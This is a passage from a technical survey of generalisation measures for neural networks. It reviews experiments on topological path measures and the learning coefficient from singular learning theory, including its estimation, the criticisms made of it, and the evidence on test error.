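The grid experiments compare networks of one size, so Tan and colleagues also varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. They used a setting known to produce double descent, in which test accuracy rises with width, falls around the point where the network can just fit its training data, then rises again. The generalisation gap did not follow this curve, and changed in one direction only up to a width multiplier of 16.

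Neither dimension tracked the gap. The Euclidean dimension showed double descent alongside test accuracy, while the loss-based dimension was erratic. Some of the narrower networks did not fit their training data, so Tan and colleagues stopped training after 250,000 steps. This does not meet the usual requirement that training converge, so the dimension may partly reflect how far each network was from converging.

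They offer two conjectures about why the dimension fails. Real training may not meet the theorems' technical assumptions, and it isn't clear which architectures and settings do. Alternatively, the mutual information between the data and the path may dominate the bound, so that changes in the dimension barely affect it. The size of the terms supports the second conjecture, because the shape of a 5,000-step path can account for at most 3.7 percentage points of the gap with 50,000 examples. Starting from memorised random labels may well increase the dependence on the data while making the path simpler, but nobody has measured this.

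### Lifetime sums and magnitude on larger networks

In 2024, Andreeva and colleagues moved to vision transformers and graph networks and replaced the dimension with lifetime sums and magnitude. They also changed the design by starting each grid from one pre-trained network with high training accuracy, so the learning rate and batch size vary only during the 5,000 recorded steps. They used Adam by default. The gap is the highest test error during those steps, checked every 100 steps, minus the final training error.

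The table gives the granulated coefficient, averaged over learning rate and batch size. The graph networks classify MNIST digits that have been turned into graphs of small patches.

| Network and data | Dimension, loss-based | Lifetime sum, loss-based | Positive magnitude, loss-based | Lifetime sum, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Swin transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
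| GraphSAGE, MNIST graphs | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST graphs | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Magnitude here uses a scale of √n, where n is the number of training examples. At a scale of 0.01, it did much worse on the graph networks, with coefficients of 0.17 and 0.35. Ordinary magnitude, which has no proven bound at moderate scales, did better than positive magnitude on both graph networks.

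The average of 0.13 for the vision transformer combines two opposite results. The dimension had a coefficient of 0.93 when only the learning rate varied. When only the batch size varied, the coefficient was −0.67, so the dimension put about five pairs in six in the wrong order. The ordinary τ was 0.61, which does not show this failure. The lifetime sum had coefficients of 0.95 for the learning rate and 0.67 for the batch size.

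The learning-rate figures are weaker evidence than they look. Andreeva and colleagues tested 18 combinations of measure and distance on this network, and nine had a coefficient of exactly 0.95. The simplest explanation is that all nine rank the learning rates in the same order, perhaps just from smallest to largest, and that 0.95 reflects how steadily the gap changes with the learning rate. Only the batch-size figures separate the measures.

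### Why the batch size defeats the dimension

One reason is that the dimension, by definition, does not depend on the size of the path. If we double every distance on a path, every lifetime sum doubles too, but the sums still grow by the same proportion as we add points, so the estimated dimension stays the same. Changing the batch size alters the noise in each step, which may mainly make the path wider or narrower. That would change the lifetime sum but not the dimension.

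This would explain a coefficient near zero, but not one of −0.67. The optimiser also seems to matter, because Andreeva and colleagues found high coefficients for the loss-based dimension when they trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. That agrees with the results of Dupuis and colleagues, who used only gradient descent.

The choice of distance also affects the lifetime sum. On the vision transformer with the Euclidean distance, the lifetime sum had a coefficient of −0.31 for the batch size. Andreeva and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they compressed the weight vectors with random projections to save memory before measuring distances.

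### Which objections also apply to lifetime sums and magnitude?

Tan and colleagues tested only the dimension, so their results do not rule out lifetime sums or magnitude. Most of their objections could still apply to those two measures, but nobody seems to have run the same tests on them.

The learning rate is an even more obvious confounder for lifetime sums. Longer steps put the recorded weight vectors further apart, which lengthens the links of the minimum spanning tree. If a higher learning rate also increases the gap, the lifetime sum will correlate with the gap whatever the topology of the path. The higher learning rate did give the larger gap in every comparison in Tuci and colleagues' later experiments on random set stability, which also continue from converged networks. The main comparisons of Andreeva and colleagues do not include the learning rate, the weight norm, or any simple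 measure of spread, such as the average distance between recorded weight vectors.

Their positive coefficients for batch size are better evidence, because they are computed with the learning rate fixed. But a smaller batch makes each step noisier, and a simple measure of that noise might track the gap as well as a topological measure does.

The most important missing test is to start training from weights fitted to random labels. A network started this way and one started normally would have different gaps even with the same learning rate, batch size and architecture, and a good path measure should rank them correctly. Another missing test is to vary the width. The Euclidean lifetime sum would probably grow with the number of weights, because more weights contribute to each distance, yet wider networks often have smaller gaps. The loss-based distance avoids this problem, but it could still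 rank the networks wrongly.

Tuci and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and GraphSAGE on graphs of MNIST digits, varying the number of training examples and using four learning rates and four batch sizes. They computed Euclidean lifetime sums from 1,500 of the 5,000 recorded steps. At each training set size, the lifetime sum correlated with the generalisation gap. With larger training sets, the same increase in the gap came with a larger increase in the lifetime sum, as their theory predicts.

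However, the lifetime sums grew with the sample size, while more data normally makes the gap smaller. So the raw lifetime sum probably ranks networks trained on different amounts of data in the wrong order unless it is corrected with the stability parameter. The correlation also became weaker with more data, especially for GraphSAGE. Tuci and colleagues suggest that networks are harder to train to a local minimum with more data.

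Zhang and Louis ask developers to check whether a new measure changes a lot when a small change in training barely affects performance. One such check would be to compare the measure under two optimisers that reach equal test accuracy. Andreeva and colleagues found that the correlations within a grid change little with the optimiser, but that does not establish whether a lifetime sum from Adam is comparable with one from gradient descent.

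### Diffusion models

A diffusion model doesn't predict class labels, so its gap is its loss on test images minus its loss on training images, where the loss is its error in predicting the noise added to an image. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares this gap with path measures for networks trained with Adam at various learning rates and batch sizes. On two photograph datasets, one of butterflies and one of flowers, the lifetime sum and positive magnitude both followed the gap closely, though positive magnitude did so slightly less well at the scale 0.01 than at √n. On MNIST, positive magnitude still followed the gap reasonably well, but the lifetime sum gave mixed results, which the paper attributes to networks that had not converged.

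The paper also tests a quantity that uses no topology, the average squared length of the gradient over the last 200 steps, multiplied by the batch size. It behaved very much like the lifetime sum, as we would expect if the lifetime sum mostly reflects how far the weights move, since the gradient drives each step. Computing the gradient's length requires no recorded path or spanning tree, so the lifetime sum would have to predict the gap better to be worth the extra work.

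### Language models

There is little evidence on language models, which Andreeva and colleagues left for later work. In 2026, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues included path measures in their tests of the sharpness dimension on GPT-2. They trained with gradient descent, with and without momentum, at five learning rates and five batch sizes, and with AdamW at four learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. The persistent homology dimension and the lifetime sum correlated with the gap in some of these settings, but less consistently than the sharpness dimension did.

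GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large modern model. Storage is one obstacle. At four bytes per parameter, 5,000 copies of GPT-2's 124 million parameters take up about 2.5 terabytes, and 5,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters would need 2,000 terabytes. The loss-based distance is more practical at that size because it needs only the losses on a sample of training examples at each step. Andreeva and colleagues found that 10% of the examples were usually enough.

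## What does the loss surface say about a network's effective size?

Researchers have to save thousands of weight vectors to measure a training path, but the learning coefficient, like the sharpness dimension, depends only on the final weights and the loss surface around them. Twice the learning coefficient acts as an effective number of parameters. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001. His theorems link it to the error on unseen data for one idealised kind of learner.

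### Why the number of parameters is the wrong count

Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different weights always give different predictions and the loss rises like a bowl in every direction from the best weights. Each parameter then adds the same amount to the complexity penalty. Neural networks are not regular. We can rescale their neurons without changing the function, so the best weights form curves or surfaces on which the loss is constant. Where two such surfaces cross, the loss is flat in more directions than elsewhere. These crossings are examples of singular points, which have far more near-optimal weights around them than the number of parameters suggests.

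The loss in this theory is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the true source of the data. Suppose we tolerate any loss up to ε above the best possible value, and let V(ε) be the volume of weights that meet this tolerance. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity.

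If a regular model has two weights and its excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with excess loss at most ε fill a disk of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. More generally, any regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

If the excess loss is w₁²w₂², the best weights lie on the two axes, which cross at the origin. On the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the area with excess loss at most ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

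| Tolerated excess loss | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

The tolerance falls by a factor of 100 from each row to the next. The area for the bowl falls by the same factor, while the other area falls by factors of about 6 and 7. In the last row, a square around the crossing covers 1% of the whole area but contains 42% of the near-optimal weights.

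The second loss comes from the smallest deep network, which has one input, two layers of one weight each and no activation function. It outputs w₂w₁x, and if the correct output is always zero, its squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂². Adding a third layer makes the loss proportional to w₁²w₂²w₃². Although the network then has three parameters, the coefficient is still ½, and the multiplicity rises to 3.

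### Resolving a singularity

For more complicated losses, we look for new coordinates u₁, u₂, … in which the excess loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) × …. Changing coordinates also scales volumes by a factor u₁^(h₁) × u₂^(h₂) × …. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such coordinates exist for every analytic function. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near each point. Algebraic geometers call finding such coordinates resolution of singularities.

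In these coordinates, the number comes from a short calculation. For a single coordinate, u^(2k) is at most ε when u is at most ε^(1/(2k)). Integrating the stretching factor u^h up to that point gives a volume proportional to

ε^((h+1)/(2k)).

So each coordinate has its own exponent, (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest exponent gives the largest volume when ε is small, so it is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity is the number of coordinates that share it. If the surface needs several patches of coordinates, we take the smallest exponent across all the patches.

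The loss w₁²w₂² already has the right form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both exponents are ½, which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, an example from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), has exponents ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼.

The bowl does need new coordinates. If we set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, the loss becomes u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponent. The factor u² gives k = 1, and the change of coordinates stretches areas by |u|, which gives h = 1. The exponent is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

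### What Watanabe proved

Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian learner. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and reweights every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. This gives the posterior. The learner predicts by averaging over the posterior instead of choosing one setting.

The Bayesian free energy, F, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data when we average over the prior. A low value means that the model, prior included, predicted the data well. For n examples,

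F = nS + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

where S is the average loss that the true distribution itself would have on the sample. The λ ln n term is the price of finding good weights. With n examples, only weights with an excess loss of about 1/n or less remain plausible. Their share of the prior is about n^(−λ), apart from the logarithm, and its negative logarithm is λ ln n. For n = 10,000, this price is 9.2 for the bowl. For the crossing, it is 4.6, and the multiplicity term lowers it to 2.4.

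The second theorem concerns new data. The expected generalisation error of the Bayesian learner, meaning its excess loss over the true distribution, is

λ/n

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. The examples must be independent draws from one source, the weights must lie in a bounded region, and the prior must be positive there. The excess loss must be analytic, which it is not for ReLU networks. The model must also be able to represent the true distribution exactly, although Lau and colleagues note that a weaker condition is often enough. The theorems describe the limit as the number of examples, n, grows while the network stays the same.

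The theorem describes the error itself, not the generalisation gap. In Watanabe's theory, the expected gap between the Bayesian learner's error on new data and its training error is 2ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) describes ν as a measure of how strongly predictions vary across the posterior. ν equals λ for regular models but can differ from it for singular ones, so even in the ideal case the coefficient λ does not determine the gap.

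The free energy also determines which of several solutions the posterior favours. At equal loss, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to compare different algorithms that fit the same data. When the losses differ, the preference depends on n. For example, a solution with a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a coefficient smaller by 5 has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 5 ln n, which holds up to about 4,170 examples. Beyond that, the posterior favours the more accurate and more complex solution. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

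### Comparison with the VC dimension

The VC bound holds for every data distribution, every classifier in the class and any number of examples. The learning coefficient λ is defined for an architecture and one true distribution, and λ/n describes the average result of one learner in the limit of many examples. This result is much sharper than the VC bound but requires much stronger assumptions.

For the network with twelve hidden neurons and 49 parameters, the bound on the VC dimension was 735. Its learning coefficient is at most 49/2 = 24.5, and the twelve rescaling directions lower this limit to 18.5. The coefficient can be lower still if the true function needs fewer than twelve neurons, whereas the VC dimension does not depend on the true function.

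This dependence on the true distribution does not explain the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues. When labels are random, the true distribution gives every class the same probability for every image. A network whose output weights are all zero represents that exactly, so with enough data a Bayesian learner would predict every class with equal probability. The Inception network memorised its labels instead. It had far more parameters than examples, so it was probably far from the large-data limit that the theorems describe.

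### Estimating the coefficient near a trained solution

Resolving the singularities of a large network by hand is impractical, so Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient λ, which is the same volume exponent computed only in a small ball around a local minimum w*. Once the tolerated loss is small, specifying the weights precisely enough to halve it takes about λ more bits. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the exponent unchanged, so rescaling neurons does not affect it.

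Their estimate comes from sampling:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take many small steps. Each one moves down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*.
3. Discard the early steps, and average the training loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by n/ln n.

The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Ignoring the pull towards w*, the steps ideally visit weights with probability proportional to exp(−(n/ln n) × loss). For the bowl with n = 10,000, the multiplier n/ln n is about 1,086. The average excess loss is then 1 divided by this multiplier, so multiplying the two gives an estimate of exactly 1.

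The crossing is harder to estimate. Even a perfect sampler gives 0.39 for n = 10,000 and 0.42 for n = 1,000,000, rather than ½, because the effect of the logarithm in the volume formula fades very slowly as n grows.

The procedure resembles measuring sharpness, except that the sampled weight changes follow the loss surface and so can be large in flat directions. Ordinary sharpness measures usually change the weights by the same amount in every direction.

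### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks can be used to test estimates of the learning coefficient because Miki Aoyagi derived the exact values for them. These networks have no activation function, so their layers together compute a single matrix product, but their loss surfaces have many singular points. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. Their estimates followed the exact values across the whole range, and remained accurate when they started from a solution found by gradient descent rather than from a known minimum.

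The coefficient does not always increase with the number of parameters. In randomly generated networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, its exact value decreased with depth, although deeper networks had more parameters.

The checks needed careful tuning. Lau and colleagues chose a different step size and chain length for each range of network sizes, and some chains still diverged. *From Global to Local* (2025) repeated the test with several sampling methods, and the ones that adapt the step size to each weight gave the best estimates. Accuracy on linear networks may not carry over to large nonlinear ones, and nobody can check this directly because their true coefficients are unknown.

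### Language models and compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on language models. If many weights near a solution work almost equally well, we should be able to store the weights crudely without much damage. They prove that a code exists whose extra length, beyond the shortest possible encoding of the data, is λ ln n to leading order. A less formal argument then suggests that the number of bits needed per weight is about

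(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters.

One study used Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. At checkpoints saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000, the researchers rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Networks with a larger estimated coefficient needed more values to stay within that limit. For each model, a straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over much of training, after the researchers left out some checkpoints.

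Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. Compressibility mostly followed the coefficient when weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, except late in the training of the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

The straight lines do not show that the coefficient has the right value. The estimates were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. Taken literally, the formula would let us store the 6.9-billion-parameter model in less than a millionth of a bit per weight, which is absurd. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values as a serious problem. Both quantities also rose during training, so another quantity that rises steadily with training steps might fit nearly as well.

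The coefficient of these models rises as they get better at predicting text. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a more complex solution can have lower free energy if its loss is low enough. A low coefficient is therefore a sign of a good model only if the models we compare have about the same training loss.

Researchers also use the estimate to find when a network changes how it solves a task. Levine describes sudden jumps in the estimate during training, which seem to mark new internal structure forming. So far this evidence comes from relatively small networks, and Levine calls the validation preliminary.

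### Grokking

Grokking is a good test for the coefficient because the training loss is the same before and after the network begins to do well on new data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p.

For such networks, the coefficient at a typical solution is half the dimension of the neurovariety, the set of functions that the architecture can compute. The earlier example with three inputs and two squaring neurons has eight parameters and a neurovariety of dimension 5, so its coefficient is 2.5 instead of 4. For a modular addition network with K hidden neurons, the coefficient is usually K(3p − 1)/2.

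In their main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024. Averaged over 100 random starts, the estimated coefficient rose and then fell as accuracy on new pairs of numbers jumped. It closely followed the loss on those pairs, although the estimate used only training data. The total curvature of the loss surface rose and fell in the same way until the network had generalised. After that, the curvature rose again while the coefficient fell further and levelled off.

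In their interpretation, the network moves from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising solution with a low one. The measurements support this, but for these values of p and K the formulas give the opposite order, with 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights, so the two numbers describe different models. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may have a lower coefficient than the generic formula predicts.

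The final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width eventually generalised. Like functional dimension, it therefore penalises extra width even when that width does not harm generalisation.

### Is training anything like Bayesian sampling?

The theorems describe an average over a posterior, but an ordinary network is a single setting of the weights found by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues say the coefficient's role is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent.

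There is some evidence that training by gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found that the probability of gradient descent reaching a particular function correlates strongly with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They show that, for reasonable training settings, if plain stochastic gradient descent settles into a steady state, its distribution near a solution is effectively a Bayesian posterior modified to account for how accessible the weights are.

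These results make the Bayesian theory a plausible guide to training, but neither proves that λ/n predicts the error of a trained network. Levine still lists the connection as an open problem. One difficulty is that training often pauses at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions, and the local coefficient has no standard definition there.

### How much do the sampler settings matter?

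The sampler underestimates the coefficient if its steps are too small to explore far enough, and overestimates it or breaks down if they are too large. The estimate can be negative when the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point. A strong pull towards w* prevents this, but it can hide the shape of the surface. Lau and colleagues have only conjectured that the estimate with this pull converges to the true local coefficient.

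Another weak point is that the estimate changes with the multiplier. Theory justifies n/ln n, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with it and used 30 instead. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also used 30, after trying a range of settings, some of which made the sampler diverge.

Researchers usually respond by keeping all settings fixed and interpreting only differences between estimates, on the assumption that the errors are similar each time. This is reasonable for checkpoints of one model, where the compression results support it, but riskier for different architectures, which may need different step sizes.

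Computation time is also a concern, since one estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises both the long sampling runs and the artificial pull towards w*, and proposes estimating the volume directly from a small number of samples.

Finite data would still be a problem even with a perfect sampler. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that for networks with many parameters, the error of the asymptotic formula could be enormous at realistic sample sizes. The modular addition task, for example, has only 53² = 2,809 possible examples, but its predicted coefficient is about 80,000.

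### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse (2023), in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, accepts the comparison between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling but objects that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. His example is a polynomial in x whose x⁴ coefficient is a single parameter and whose constant term is a product of five parameters. He argues that this model is biased towards x⁴ over the constant function 1.

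The preference for x⁴ is weaker than he suggests. With unlimited data, the learning coefficient is 5/2 for both functions. x⁴ has an advantage only because its multiplicity is higher, 11 against 7, so that advantage grows like ln ln n.

Lau and colleagues, in their reply to Skalse, give a clearer example with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (a random lookup table).

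The simple function, at w = 1, has a coefficient of ½. The lookup table, at w = 0, has a coefficient of 1/16 because small changes to w there hardly alter the function. This model is therefore biased towards the lookup table. They conclude that the coefficient measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, and agree that a bias towards low coefficients cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions.

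A possible answer is that real networks are not built like this. If a narrow network generated the data, a wider one has spare neurons whose weights can change without affecting the output. That lowers the coefficient, so wide networks would favour functions that narrow ones can compute. Skalse agrees that simpler functions probably have lower coefficients in neural networks, but replies that the explanation then comes from this assumption about networks, and the theorems add little.

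### The evidence on test error

The most direct evidence comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained a ResNet18 image network on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time, with five random starts for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. Most of the networks had reached a training loss near zero, so the training loss could not have separated them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still cites the coefficient's ability to distinguish networks with similar training losses.

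The experiment does not compare the coefficient with the baselines of Tan and colleagues (the weight norm and the ratio of learning rate to batch size), so the coefficient may do no better. The plots show trends for one architecture on one dataset, without rank correlations, and do not compare networks with the same learning rate, batch size and momentum.

The grokking and Pythia results follow networks through training, so they don't show whether the coefficient can rank separately trained ones. Nobody seems to have tested the coefficient on the grid of Jiang and colleagues, or on networks that first learned random labels and then the true ones. The second test would suit it well, since all the networks could have the same architecture and sampler settings.
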